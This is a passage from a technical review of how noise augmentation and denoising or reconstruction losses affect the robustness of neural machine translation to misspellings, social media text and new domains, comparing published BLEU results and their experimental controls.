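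The choice of replacement words made little difference on clean text but a great deal on noisy text. Takase and Kiyono replaced 10% of the source words in the test sets with random ones and obtained these averages:

| Perturbation during training | Clean test text | 10% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.88 | 17.80 |
| Random words | 27.57 | 18.93 |
| Words with similar embeddings | 27.37 | 23.13 |
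| Similar words and word dropout | 27.57 | 23.58 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 27.34 | 18.08 |

Training on similar words added 5.3 points on the noisy test, compared with 1.1 for random words. This is surprising because the test noise consisted of random words, which should have favoured the model trained on them. The paper doesn't explain the result. The rule for picking similar words can return the original word, so fewer words may have been changed in training than the nominal rate implies, but it isn't obvious why milder noise would protect the model better.

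Changing the replacement rule had a larger effect than almost any restoring loss. The effect of adding a loss may therefore depend heavily on the corruption used with it. BLISS, for example, replaces words at random, and its published results don't show whether token recovery would still help if the replacements were similar words.

### Making the outputs agree

Corrupted inputs can also serve as a consistency check. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction Difference Regularization against Perturbation for Neural Machine Translation*, ran each sentence through the model twice, once clean and once with 5% of the words dropped, and penalised any difference between the two sets of predictions. For corruption of the source alone, the loss has the form

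$$L=L_{\text{main}}(x,y)+\gamma\,R\big[\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<j},x),\;p(\cdot\mid y_{<j},\tilde{x})\,\big]$$

where $R$ adds up the absolute differences between the two probability distributions at each output place $j$, and $\gamma$ is 1. Suppose that the model gives "Vögel" and "Enten" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the clean sentence, and 0.5 each for the damaged one. The penalty at that place is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The model doesn't have to restore the input, and the main loss uses only the clean sentence.

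Guo and colleagues designed the method after finding that dropping or replacing 5% of the input words raised the probability of the correct output token in as many as 30% to 40% of cases. They took this as a sign that the model had not yet learned the clean example properly, and argued that training on the corrupted version makes the problem worse. In one experiment, they used corrupted inputs only for the output tokens whose probability had fallen. The English-German score was 33.73, compared with 33.20 when they used corrupted inputs for every token and 32.55 for plain training. Using them only for the tokens whose probability had risen gave 30.16.

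They tested the full method with the smaller Transformer on three language pairs. On 4.5 million English-German pairs, plain training averaged 32.09 over five test sets, word dropout 32.77, and the consistency penalty with source-side dropout 33.89. The penalty's gain of 1.12 points over word dropout is larger than the 0.4 to 0.7 points that Token Drop's restoring losses added on clean text, although the studies used different data. On 20 million Chinese-English pairs, word dropout gained 0.22 points over plain training and the penalty gained 0.78 to 1.00.

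Much of this benefit doesn't depend on corrupted inputs. Transformers normally switch off random parts of the network during training, so two passes over the same clean sentence give different predictions. In an ablation on the combined English-German test sets, penalising only these differences raised the score from 32.55 to 34.10, and adding source-word dropout raised it to 34.50. Source-word dropout without the random differences in the network reached 33.97, so either disturbance alone produced most of the gain.

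R-Drop, an earlier method, trains a model to give similar outputs on two passes over the same input, which differ only through dropout. *Deterministic Reversible Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2024) compares it with BPE-dropout, which varies how words split into subwords. On a German-English test set with random errors in about 1% to 3% of the characters, the plain Transformer fell from 35.26 to 32.19 BLEU. R-Drop started higher, at 37.40, but lost the same 3.1 points. BPE-dropout fell only from 36.54 to 35.00. Comparing clean and noisy scores therefore shows that training for agreement improved the translations without making them more robust to these errors, while varying the inputs roughly halved the loss.

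### Why the studies disagree

The differences are easier to see when the gains from corruption and from the loss are side by side. All figures are BLEU points.

| Comparison | Test text | Gain from corruption | Further gain from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Drop, three directions | Clean | 0.7 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| BLISS losses on SwitchOut, English-German | Clean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dual-channel decoding, English subwords | 30% misspelled | 10.0 | −0.4 |
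| Controlled denoising, English subwords | 30% misspelled | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Denoising decoder, two test sets | Social media | 2.6 and 1.4 | −0.1 and 3.2 |
| Error labels | Dialogue | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Secoco | Dialogue | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Secoco | Noisy news | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The loss's percentage share of the improvement varies partly because the gain from training on corrupted inputs varies. A plain model almost fails when 30% of the words are misspelled, so any training on misspellings improves it greatly and the loss's share looks small. The loss's absolute gains are more comparable, but they still range from slightly negative to above 3 points.

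The type of corruption may explain some of this range. A misspelled or replaced word still leaves a token in the input, and the translation loss already trains the model to interpret it. When a word is dropped, the encoder has to detect the gap, and a loss that marks the gap supplies information that the model would otherwise have to infer from the translation. This would fit the dialogue results, though the small improvement in recovering pronouns counts against it.

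The measured benefit of a loss also depends on how strong the control is. On the same dialogue test set, augmentation alone gained 1.4 points in the experiment with error labels but only 0.8 in the one with Secoco. The models differed in size and context, but if Secoco's control had also gained 1.4, its loss would have added 1.6 points instead of 2.2. *PiDA* (2026) fine-tuned a Vietnamese-English speech translation system on text with recognition errors. Random substitutions scored about 27.45 BLEU on speech input, and a mixture of clean text and real recognition errors scored 27.43. Training on the real errors without clean text scored 28.06, but lowered the score on clean input by 1.04 points. Removing the clean text therefore had about as much effect as many restoring losses.

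Random variation between runs is another likely cause. The papers on Token Drop, BLISS, Secoco and the methods of Passban and colleagues don't report repeated runs. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2021) trained every system three times on sets of 130,000 to 190,000 sentence pairs. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.6 BLEU. If two systems each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between single runs of them has a standard deviation of 0.42, about twice the gain that BLISS's losses added to SwitchOut in translation. Scores may vary less with larger training sets, but a gain of 0.2 BLEU from one run is weak evidence whatever the size of the training set.

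SwitchOut did less well when Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues tested it again. It gained 0.6 points in English-German, but in the other five translation directions the change was between −0.4 and +0.1. They also tried an auxiliary task in which the decoder reproduces the source sentence, without any corruption. It gained 0.6 in English-German and 0.3 or less elsewhere. Their most successful tasks changed the target, for example by reversing its word order, to make the decoder rely more on the encoder. A combination of three such tasks gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over plain training across all six directions. However, *Leveraging Sentence-oriented Augmentation and Transformer-Based Architecture for Vietnamese-Bahnaric Translation* (2026) reports that a simple augmentation of sentence boundaries could match any of these tasks when training data were scarce.

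Unequal computing time can also favour one side. Takase and Kiyono trained on 160,000 German-English pairs and averaged three runs. At first, adversarial perturbation scored 36.09 and word dropout 35.64. Adversarial training takes about twice as long, so they then gave the simple methods twice as many steps. Word dropout rose to 36.06, and word dropout combined with similar-word replacement reached 36.22. Guo and colleagues' consistency penalty also needs two passes for every sentence, but on the English-German data they trained with it for the same number of epochs as with word dropout. Some of its advantage might disappear if word dropout had the same computing time. Computing time matters less for BLISS because its classifiers add little computation, and unequal tuning is the greater concern there.

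Finally, a weak baseline leaves more room for a loss to help. BLISS scored 53.2 on the CoNLL-2014 grammar test, 2.0 points above plain training. Takase and Kiyono started from a larger model, already trained on synthetic corrections, that scored 61.62 on the same test. Random replacement and word dropout raised the score to between 62.2 and 62.3, averaged over five runs, a gain of about 0.7 points without any restoring loss. The BLISS experiments used only the smaller Transformer, trained from scratch, so it is unknown whether token recovery would improve a system as strong as Takase and Kiyono's.

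## Tests on natural noise, unseen noise and new domains

Developers can't predict every error that users will make, so a model also needs to handle noise that wasn't in its training data. Training on one kind of noise usually helps little with another, although training on random letter deletions does help with real misspellings. On social media posts and in new subject areas, models trained with denoising losses have typically scored about 1 to 2 BLEU points higher than models trained without them. Most of these experiments don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the corrupted inputs.

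### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained recurrent models on 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The models built each word's vector from its letters. For natural noise, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling with a misspelled version. This changed about 40% of the words in the German test set. They also generated synthetic noise by swapping two neighbouring letters, shuffling all the letters of a word, or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The German-English BLEU scores measure how well training on each kind of noise carried over to the other kinds.

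| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Shuffled letters | Keyboard typos | Natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Shuffled letters | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural misspellings | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Shuffled letters and keyboard typos | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
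| All three of the above | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on and badly on most others. Training on shuffled letters also protected against swaps, which are just mild shuffles, but it lowered the score on keyboard typos from 6.4 to 3.0. Training on synthetic noise raised the score on natural misspellings by 1.6 points at most. Training on a mixture of noise types protected against every type in the mixture but lowered the score on clean text by about 3 points.

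The score of 34.6 for training on natural misspellings is too high a target for a model trained without them, because the training and test sets take their misspellings from the same collection. The German collection covers only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so a model can learn these roughly 3,400 forms as extra vocabulary. The training data also rarely contains the correct forms, because the program replaced every word with a recorded misspelling. This probably explains the drop to 25.8 on clean text.

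Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting the spelling of the input before translation. Google Translate scored 18.6 BLEU on misspelled German, compared with 38.7 on clean text. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell checker for every detected error raised the score to 25.0, recovering about a third of the loss. In Czech, the spell checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

### Why synthetic noise sometimes helps with real misspellings

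Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion with the same kind of test in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They trained a Transformer on TED talks, again with word vectors built from letters. During training, they left each word intact with 60% probability and otherwise deleted, inserted or replaced a letter or swapped two adjacent letters, each with 10% probability. On German text with natural misspellings in 39% of the words, this raised the score from 12.5 to 23.3 BLEU, recovering half of the loss caused by the misspellings. The gain was 8.0 points in French and 2.3 in Czech, and scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

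Their ablations on the misspelled German text may explain why the two studies disagree. The model scored 12.5 when trained without noise and 23.3 when trained with all four types.

| Training noise | Only this type | All types except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Inserted letters | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Replaced letters | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swapped letters | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletion matters most, and Belinkov and Bisk never deleted or inserted letters in their synthetic noise. They examined about 40 of the German misspellings by hand and classed 32% as omissions and 34% as phonetic errors. Some of the phonetic errors also leave out a letter, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" (nevertheless) and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" (got). The two studies' results are fairly consistent, since Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture without deletion scored 15.0, about the same as the 15.6 for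 Belinkov and Bisk's best synthetic mixture.

Belinkov and Bisk also altered nearly every eligible word and trained on one fixed noisy copy of the data, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean and generated new errors in every pass. The models differed too, and no experiment separates the effects of these factors. Much of the disagreement is also about what the scores are compared with. A score of 23.3 is a large improvement on 12.5, but still about 10 points below the same model's score on clean text.

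The benefit is also much smaller at ordinary error rates. Synthetic noise raised the score from 27.9 to 31.3 when 9.7% of the German words were misspelled, but only from 32.7 to 33.0 when 2.4% were.

These tests insert isolated misspellings into well-edited talks, whereas *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) uses 2,223 Czech sentences that people typed into a translation website, together with corrected versions and English translations. A model trained on a mixture of original and noised data did much better on these sentences than a model trained on clean data, and lost little on the corrected versions. Running a separate grammar-correction system on the input to the model trained on clean data also helped, but less than training on noise.

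### Social media is a different problem

Karpukhin and colleagues' noise made little difference on MTNT, the corpus of Reddit posts used in several earlier experiments. French-English translation rose from 23.6 to 24.1 BLEU and English-French fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Reddit posts contain fewer spelling errors than one might expect and differ from edited text mainly in their slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". A few random letter changes don't imitate these features.

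Adding such features by hand isn't enough either. In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) took a French-English model trained on parliamentary debates and trained it further on 100,000 debate sentences into which they had inserted spelling and grammar errors, swear words and emoticons. Its score on Reddit posts fell from 14.4 to 13.5. They suggest that inserting swear words at random places misrepresents how people use them.

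Back-translation worked better. Two translation models, trained on TED talks and on Reddit posts, turned the French debate sentences into English and back into French. Training on this text raised the score to 18.7. The score rose to 20.5 when a tag marked the sentences as Reddit text so that the two models would imitate that style. The models that produced the noise had learned from about 19,000 real posts with translations, so these results aren't evidence that the method protects against unseen noise. Training directly on those posts gave a score of 23.7.

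Training on the hand-made noise first helped somewhat. When Vaibhav and colleagues trained the model on the noisy debates and then on the real posts, it scored 25.1, compared with 24.1 when they used clean TED talks for the first step. The two kinds of text also differ in ways other than noise, so the noise may not account for the whole difference.

### Restoring context vectors

If real noise is unpredictable, training noise could be designed not to resemble any particular error. *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations* (Xu, Aw and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method based on this idea, Context-Enhanced Reconstruction (CER). It adds 10,000 made-up words to the source vocabulary, each with a random embedding that changes during training, and replaces 10% of the source words with them. "The old man feeds two birds" might become "the old man feeds two #4711". Pairing a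 made-up word with "Vögel" ("birds") does no damage because the made-up word has no meaning of its own, whereas replacing "birds" with a random real word such as "lamps" would teach the model a false translation of "lamps".

The made-up word also affects its neighbours' vectors through self-attention. CER therefore adds a small network after self-attention, the noise adaptation layer, which learns to turn the disturbed vectors back into the clean ones:

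$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\big\lVert c_l(x)-\text{NAL}\big(c_l(\tilde{x})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $c_l$ is the output of self-attention in encoder layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers. The replacement does not change the sentence length, so the loss can compare the vectors position by position. The full version applies a similar loss in the decoder, where the corruption replaces a word's embedding with the average of its three nearest neighbours.

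Xu and colleagues trained models on 1.25 million Chinese-English and 2.16 million French-English sentence pairs and tested them on news and on real social media posts. Each French column in the table is an average over two test sets.

| Model | Chinese news | Chinese social media | French news | French social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 45.0 | 22.4 | 30.4 | 26.6 |
| SwitchOut, no restoring loss | 45.2 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 26.6 |
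| CER in the encoder only | 45.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 27.4 |
| Full CER | 46.0 | 24.0 | 31.6 | 27.8 |

The French model gained 1.2 BLEU points on both news and social media, so CER improved translation in general and didn't make the model more robust. The Chinese model gained 1.6 points on social media and 1.0 on news. With CER only in the encoder, the difference was larger, with gains of 1.4 points on social media and 0.4 on news. The larger gains on social media are some evidence that CER protects against unseen noise, because its made-up words don't imitate anything in the posts.

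It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reconstruction loss, because no version used the made-up words without it. The best comparison is with SwitchOut, which gained half as much as CER on the Chinese posts but uses different corruption. Xu and colleagues also continued training from the plain model. For the social media test sets, they reported the best test results instead of using a development set to choose the model, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

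The adaptation layer remains in use after training, unlike the classifiers in BLISS. Switching it off lowered the Chinese social media score by 1.2 points, which was most of the gain. Training the self-attention layers to produce matching vectors, instead of adding a separate layer, reduced the improvement by at least 0.4 points. Replacing the loss with a discriminator, as in Cheng and colleagues' 2018 method, also worked less well.

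CER still helped when the model was trained on real posts. Further training on the MTNT posts gave 35.2 and 37.4 BLEU on the two French test sets, and adding CER at this stage raised the scores to 37.3 and 38.7. The benefit was much smaller in a stronger system trained on 25 million Chinese-English pairs. Further training on 125,000 social media examples raised its score from 39.0 to 40.6, and CER added only 0.26 points.

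### A denoising decoder in the 2019 robustness task

*Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) describes the shared task that the second French social media set came from. Eleven teams submitted 23 systems for translating noisy Reddit comments, and every system improved greatly on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues entered their denoising-decoder system, which beat augmentation alone on this set but not on the older MTNT set.

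These results don't show protection against unseen noise either, because the model that generated the noisy training sentences had learned from MTNT posts. The denoising decoder also made mistakes that augmentation alone avoided. For example, in a question about playing on "pc", it changed the word to "peloton", which became "pellets" in the translation, while the plain model trained on the same synthetic noise translated "pc" correctly. Secoco's gains on dialogue and speech have a similar limitation, since its training noise also matched the tests.

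### Subject areas absent from training

A change of domain can lower translation quality more than spelling errors do. For *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German-English Transformer on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences. It scored 61.5 BLEU on medical text but averaged 11.7 on software manuals, the Koran, legal texts and film subtitles. A model trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 on the same four test sets, so the difficulty of the texts explains only part of the drop.

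Many of the bad translations were hallucinations, fluent sentences that don't convey the source. The medical model translated a subtitle that means "but be subtle about it" as a statement about patients with kidney problems. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them, and classed 35% of the out-of-domain translations as hallucinations. An older statistical system hallucinated in only 4% of cases, even though its BLEU score (11.8) was almost the same.

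A translation that ignores the source can't easily be translated back, which suggests a loss that requires the model to recover the source from its own translation. If $\hat{y}$ is a translation sampled from the model, the added term is

$$L_{\text{rec}}=-\log p(x\mid\hat{y})$$

Unlike the other restoring losses, this one uses uncorrupted input. Müller and colleagues first tried to recover the source from the decoder's internal vectors, but the loss soon became insignificant, and they suspected that the model could store the source in those vectors. Recovering it from the translated words instead makes such copying harder.

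The method needs a model that translates in both directions, so the fair control is a two-way model trained without the reconstruction loss. The table also includes distillation and reranking. Distillation trains a new model on the first model's translations of the training data, while reranking uses reverse translation to help choose among 50 candidate translations. The second language pair is German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 speakers. The training data for this pair is 100,000 pairs of mostly legal text, and the test data comes from blogs.

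| Model | Medical | Other domains | Romansh legal text | Romansh blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 61.5 | 11.7 | 52.5 | 18.9 |
| Distillation | 61.1 | 13.1 | 52.5 | 19.3 |
| Two-way model | 61.4 | 11.7 | 52.8 | 19.6 |
| Two-way model with reconstruction | 61.5 | 12.5 | 53.4 | 21.2 |
| Two-way model with reranking | 62.7 | 11.8 | 53.1 | 21.4 |
| Reconstruction and reranking | 62.8 | 13.0 | 53.3 | 21.6 |

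Compared with the two-way control, reconstruction added 0.8 points in the four unfamiliar English domains and 1.6 on the Romansh blogs. With reranking, its advantage on the blogs fell to 0.2 points, so reverse translation helped about as much there whether the model used it during training or only when choosing an output. Distillation did better than reconstruction in English, although it involves no reconstruction. The largest of these gains closes only a small part of the 24-point gap between the medical model and the model trained on all domains.

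The hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% with reconstruction and to 33% with distillation. With about 400 out-of-domain sentences, the 6-point drop has a standard error of roughly 3 points if the samples are independent, so the result is suggestive but not firm. The translations also became less fluent. The manual evaluation didn't include the two-way control, so two-way training itself may have caused part of the reduction.

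### Letting a denoising model write the training data

A model that restores text can also create new training examples. In *SSMBA*, Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) corrupt a training sentence and fill in the damaged places by sampling from a pre-trained BERT model's predictions. For example, the method might mask the last word of "the old man feeds two birds" and replace it with "ducks". A translation model trained on the original data then translates the new sentence, so the German can use "Enten" instead of "Vögel". The final model trains on ordinary sentence pairs with only the main loss.

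If denoising moves corrupted inputs back towards the data, it should produce nearby but different sentences that cover more of the language without being obviously wrong. For their translation tests, Ng and colleagues generated five versions of each German sentence and averaged the scores of three training runs. They used the same medical and Romansh training sources as Müller and colleagues, but the baselines scored differently in the two papers, so their results aren't comparable.

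| Training data | Medical | Other domains | Romansh legal text | Romansh blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 57.0 | 10.2 | 51.5 | 12.2 |
| Word dropout | 56.3 | 10.2 | 50.2 | 12.2 |
| SwitchOut | 55.5 | 9.3 | 51.3 | 13.6 |
| SSMBA | 54.9 | 10.7 | 52.0 | 14.7 |

SSMBA gained 2.4 points on the Romansh blogs, 1.1 more than SwitchOut. In the other test it gained only 0.4 points on unfamiliar domains and lost 2.1 on medical text. Ng and colleagues note that medical language differs greatly from the denoising model's training text, so the model's replacements may fit poorly.

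SSMBA had two advantages over the other methods in this comparison. Its BERT model was trained on a large amount of German text that the other methods didn't use. It also used an existing model to translate the new sentences, which resembles distillation, and distillation helped on its own in Müller and colleagues' tests. The results support using a denoising model when training data are scarce, but they don't show that a denoising loss would have the same effect.

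The method also helped text classifiers. Their accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another rose from 80.6% to 82.4% on unfamiliar genres. In a test on clothing reviews, the size of the denoising model made little difference, and the best results came from corrupting 45% of the tokens, far more than BLISS does.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Some of the strongest results on unseen noise come from image classifiers. These networks have no decoder and output a single label, so the results may not carry over to translation. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with an added loss for predicting which way an image had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). This resembles position prediction more than token recovery, because the network identifies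 how the image was rearranged and doesn't fill in missing content.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifier trained with the rotation loss on 19 kinds of damage, including blur, snow and random noise, none of which they had used in training. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.9% on damaged images, but only from 94.7% to 95.5% on clean ones, so the loss improved robustness as well as general accuracy. The gain was 11.6 percentage points with Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell only with JPEG compression. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that predicting rotation requires the network to learn shapes, which survive such damage better than textures do. They didn't test a classifier trained on rotated images without the rotation loss, so this experiment also lacks a control for the effect of augmentation alone.

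In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the same loss again after training. For each test image, their method takes ten small training steps on the rotation task, classifies the image with the adjusted network, and then discards the adjustment. These steps need no human labels, because the rotation applied to the image serves as the label.

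On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set meant to match the original, the error rate was 17.4% with plain training, 16.7% with the rotation loss during training, and 15.9% with test-time training added. The set has only 2,000 images, so these improvements amount to 14 and 16 images. The evidence from 15 kinds of artificial damage is stronger, since test-time training beat the fixed network on all of them.

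As with an auxiliary loss during training, the method should help when the gradients of the two losses, $g_m$ and $g_a$, have a positive dot product $g_m\cdot g_a$. Sun and colleagues proved that a suitably small step lowers the main loss if this product is large enough and the main loss is smooth and convex. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, but across 75 damaged test sets the product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy. The extra steps didn't help with images of aeroplanes. Many had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in the sky can look natural at any angle.

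*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses a true denoising loss at test time, training the model to restore hidden parts of the image. This is harder to apply to noisy text because the program has no clean version to use as the target. If a user types "brids", a token-recovery loss would train the encoder to reproduce the misspelling.

### How far the protection reaches

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of difference between the test and training data than for others. Figures are in BLEU points unless marked otherwise.

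| Test | Effect of corruption alone | Effect of a restoring or similar loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise seen in training | Shuffled German letters: +32.6 | Familiar misspellings: −1.2 to +0.8 beyond augmentation |
| A different synthetic noise | Keyboard typos after training on shuffled letters: −3.4 | Damaged images: +4.6 percentage points, with no augmentation control |
| Unseen natural misspellings | Random letter changes: +2.3 to +10.9 when every listed word is misspelled | Not tested separately |
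| Social media, without training on posts | SwitchOut: +0.8 in Chinese and about 0 in French | CER: +1.6 and +1.2 over plain training, with the corruption included |
| New domain | SwitchOut: −1.0 in English and +1.4 in Romansh | Reconstruction without corruption: +0.8 and +1.6 over the two-way control |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the restoring loss on unseen noise in text. A direct test would train two models on the same random corruption, one with token recovery and one without, and compare them on real errors that neither had seen. The labelling loss that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested on dialogue gives reason for caution, because its classifier detected real typos only about half as often as artificial ones. A model can therefore learn to detect its training noise well without detecting real errors equally well.

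## Joint training, denoising pre-training and the effect of scale

A denoising loss needs no translations, so developers can apply it to as much ordinary text as they can collect. Most large experiments do this, which makes their results harder to interpret. BLISS restores only the task's own inputs, whereas a model that also restores millions of extra German sentences has been trained on far more German than its baseline, so any gain combines the effect of the objective with the effect of more text.

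No experiment can completely separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of the denoising objective, because a model can't learn from the text without some objective. Researchers can, however, compare denoising with back-translation, the usual alternative way to use the same text. In back-translation, they use a model for the reverse direction to translate real target-language sentences into the source language, then add the resulting pairs to the training data. If the two methods produce similar gains, the text itself probably accounts for much of the gain.

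### Crossing a translation with a denoising example

Cheng and colleagues, who expected little from simply adding a denoising loss, designed F2-XEnDec to combine translation and denoising within single sentences. For English-German translation, it starts with a German sentence that has no translation, optionally shuffles neighbouring words, and masks about half of them. Regenerating the original sentence gives an ordinary denoising loss, $L_{F_1}$. The method then crosses the corrupted German sentence $x'$ with the English side $x$ of a translated pair:

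$$\tilde{x}_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,x'_i$$

Each $m_i$ is randomly 0 or 1 and determines which sentence supplies the word at position $i$. Suppose the German sentence is "sie kauft heute drei rote Äpfel" ("she is buying three red apples today"), and corruption turns it into "sie ___ drei heute ___ Äpfel". If we cross this with "the old man feeds two birds" and take the English words at positions 1, 2 and 5, we get "the old drei heute two Äpfel".

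The target is also a mixture. At each output place $j$, the label combines the word $y_j$ from the real translation with the word $y'_j$ from the German sentence:

$$h(\tilde{y}_j)=\frac{1}{Z}\Big[h(y_j)\sum_i A_{ji}m_i+h(y'_j)\sum_i A'_{ji}(1-m_i)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is a word's label vector, $A_{ji}$ and $A'_{ji}$ are the model's attention weights on input position $i$ when it produces each word, and $Z$ makes the label weights sum to one. In an invented example for the last position, suppose the attention weights for "Vögel" are 0.8 on "birds" and 0.2 on "two", while those for "Äpfel" are 0.9 on "Äpfel" and 0.1 on the blank before the original last word. The crossed sentence contains "two" and "Äpfel" but neither "birds" nor the blank, so "Vögel" gets a weight of 0.2 and "Äpfel" gets 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 1.1, gives a label that is 18% "Vögel" and 82% "Äpfel". The loss on these mixed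 examples, $L_{F_2}$, and the denoising loss each have the same weight as the translation loss.

Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of the method with the smaller Transformer and 4.5 million English-German pairs.

| Training | Extra text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | No | 28.70 |
| Denoising pre-training, then translation | Yes | 28.77 |
| Translation plus a denoising loss | Yes | 29.21 |
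| Translation plus crossover between translated pairs | No | 29.23 |
| Full F2-XEnDec | Yes | 30.46 |

Crossover without extra text and a denoising loss with extra text each gained about half a point. The full method gained 1.76 points, more than the sum of those two gains. When the extra text contained about as many German sentences as there were translated pairs, the score was 29.84. It rose to 30.46 with five times as many sentences as pairs and fell to 30.22 with ten times as many.

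Part of the gain also comes from two training techniques that have little to do with denoising. F2-XEnDec randomly drops some attention weights when it mixes the labels, and it gradually replaces the correct words in the labels with the model's own predictions. Without these techniques the score was 29.87, so they account for about a third of the improvement over the baseline.

Pre-training made almost no difference to the final score. The pre-trained model was ahead early in training, but its lead disappeared as training on translations continued. Starting F2-XEnDec from the pre-trained model even lowered its score from 30.46 to 29.70.

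With the larger Transformer, simple joint training did better than one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' argument. Adding BART's denoising loss raised the English-German score by 1.4 points, from 29.47 to 30.88, whereas the denoising loss added 0.5 in the smaller model. The corruption may have differed between these experiments, so model size isn't the only possible reason for the larger gain. On 36 million English-French pairs, where the baseline scored 43.37, the effect of adding French text through joint training depended on the denoising loss. MASS lowered the score slightly to 43.00, while BART raised it to 44.18. F2-XEnDec reached 45.15.

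Back-translation was even less predictable. It reached 32.09 in English-German, half a point above F2-XEnDec, but lowered the English-French score to 35.90. When Cheng and colleagues used back-translations as the noisy sentences inside F2-XEnDec, the scores rose to 33.70 in English-German and 46.19 in English-French.

F2-XEnDec also scored higher than the plain Transformer at every noise level when some English words were replaced with their German translations (code-switching) or dropped. Its advantage was clearest with code-switching, the noise most like its training, since crossover puts German words into English sentences. The test didn't include a model with the simple denoising loss or one with crossover alone, so it can't show which part of the method produced the advantage.

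### One model for many languages

Extra text should be most valuable for languages with few translations, and developers often train one model on many languages so that these can benefit from the others. In *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Zhai and Hassan added both a masked-token loss on the encoder and a denoising loss on the decoder to models covering English and ten other languages. They used 5 million extra sentences per language and also tried back-translation with text from the same collection. Averaging their test scores over the ten languages gives these results:

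| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| With denoising | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| With back-translation | 29.7 | 24.4 |
| With both | 30.8 | 25.3 |

Denoising and back-translation improved translation into English by almost the same amount, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the monolingual text. Back-translation improved translation out of English by more than twice as much as denoising did. Adding denoising to back-translation gained about another point in each direction. This is better evidence that the denoising objective itself helps, because back-translation had already used the target-language sentences. The test is imperfect, since the masked-token loss is also computed on source-language sentences that back-translation leaves out.

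The same problem affects the comparison of the two losses. On validation data, the German-English score was 36.5 with neither loss, 36.3 with the masked-token loss, 37.7 with the denoising decoder and 38.7 with both. The corresponding Turkish-English scores were 20.0, 21.0, 21.7 and 22.9. The denoising decoder helped more, but it used English text, while the masked-token loss used text in the other languages. In the models that translated in all directions, adding the masked-token loss to the denoising decoder raised the Turkish-English score by 1.1 points and changed the other three reported scores by 0.2 or less.

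Wang, Zhai and Hassan also measured how well the model generalised to translating between two languages it had seen paired only with English. For Estonian-Hindi, the model scored 5.0 with translated pairs only, 4.9 with back-translation, and 9.3 with both back-translation and denoising. For German-Czech, back-translation lowered the score from 15.2 to 7.8, and adding denoising raised it only to 12.0. Adding denoising improved on back-translation alone in all the pairs they reported, though many of the translations remained poor.

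Joint training beat pre-training in this study too. The jointly trained multilingual model scored higher on translation out of English than mBART, a released model pre-trained to denoise text in 25 languages, when mBART was fine-tuned on the same translated pairs. mBART's pre-training used 55 billion English tokens, compared with about 100 million for the joint model. But mBART was apparently fine-tuned on one language pair at a time, while the joint model was trained on all ten. Some of the joint model's advantage may therefore come from multilingual training rather than from the joint schedule.

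*No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's project to translate between about 200 languages, also trained on translation and a self-supervised task together. This improved translation, and for languages with little translated text it helped more into English than out of English. That gave the developers an extra reason to use joint training for the 3.3-billion-parameter model that produced their back-translations, because creating training pairs for translation out of English requires translating real text from the other languages into English.

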